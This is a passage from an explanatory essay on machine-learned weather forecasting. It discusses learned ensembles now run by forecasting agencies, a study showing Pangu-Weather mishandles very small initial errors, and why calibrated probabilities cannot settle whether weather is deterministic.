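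Weather services soon adopted the method. On 1 July 2025 the European Centre began running its own learned ensemble daily alongside its physical one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which scored better than its predecessor on 99.9% of combinations of quantity and forecast length. In December the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a learned ensemble of 31 members, which it also combines with the 31 members of its physical ensemble. All these systems still depend on physical models for their training data and for estimates of the present weather.

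A good score doesn't guarantee that a learned model has the right dynamics. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested one called Pangu-Weather in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). When the starting errors were as large as those of today's observations, the forecast errors grew realistically. When Selz and Craig made the starting errors far smaller, the forecast errors grew much too slowly. In a physical model, such tiny errors grow very fast at first, because they soon change where individual storm clouds form.

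This hardly affects daily forecasts, because no observations are that accurate. But someone who used Pangu-Weather to study how far ahead weather can be predicted would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Physical models and Palmer's account of the equations for fluids both suggest a fixed limit. Pangu-Weather produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble, so the result may not apply to GenCast or its successors. It does show why we can't infer from a test with errors of one size how a model behaves with errors of another.

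### Calibration and determinism

If a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated over thousands of cases, they are more than opinion, because they match how often the forecast events happen. Someone who gave very different probabilities for the same groups of days would get a worse score. This fits the view that the dynamics constrain the probabilities. But we should also expect it if probability measures ignorance, because a sensible person's uncertainty ought to reflect the evidence and the known frequencies.

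Calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. When Ben says 80%, Ann says 31%, yet both are calibrated because, as in the roulette example, their numbers describe different groups of days. Laplace's demon would say 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, and would also be calibrated, with a Brier score of zero. Anyone who thinks one of these numbers is the real chance of rain needs a reason other than calibration.

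Calibration also can't show whether the weather is deterministic. GenCast draws new random numbers at every step, while the double pendulum's ensemble needs none after the start, yet both methods can give calibrated probabilities for a deterministic system. If the weather is deterministic, Ben's score of 0.111 comes entirely from what he doesn't know, but if it is intrinsically random, part of that score may be impossible to remove. When a better instrument or model lowers the score, some of the earlier uncertainty must have been ignorance, but what remains could still be either ignorance or intrinsic randomness.
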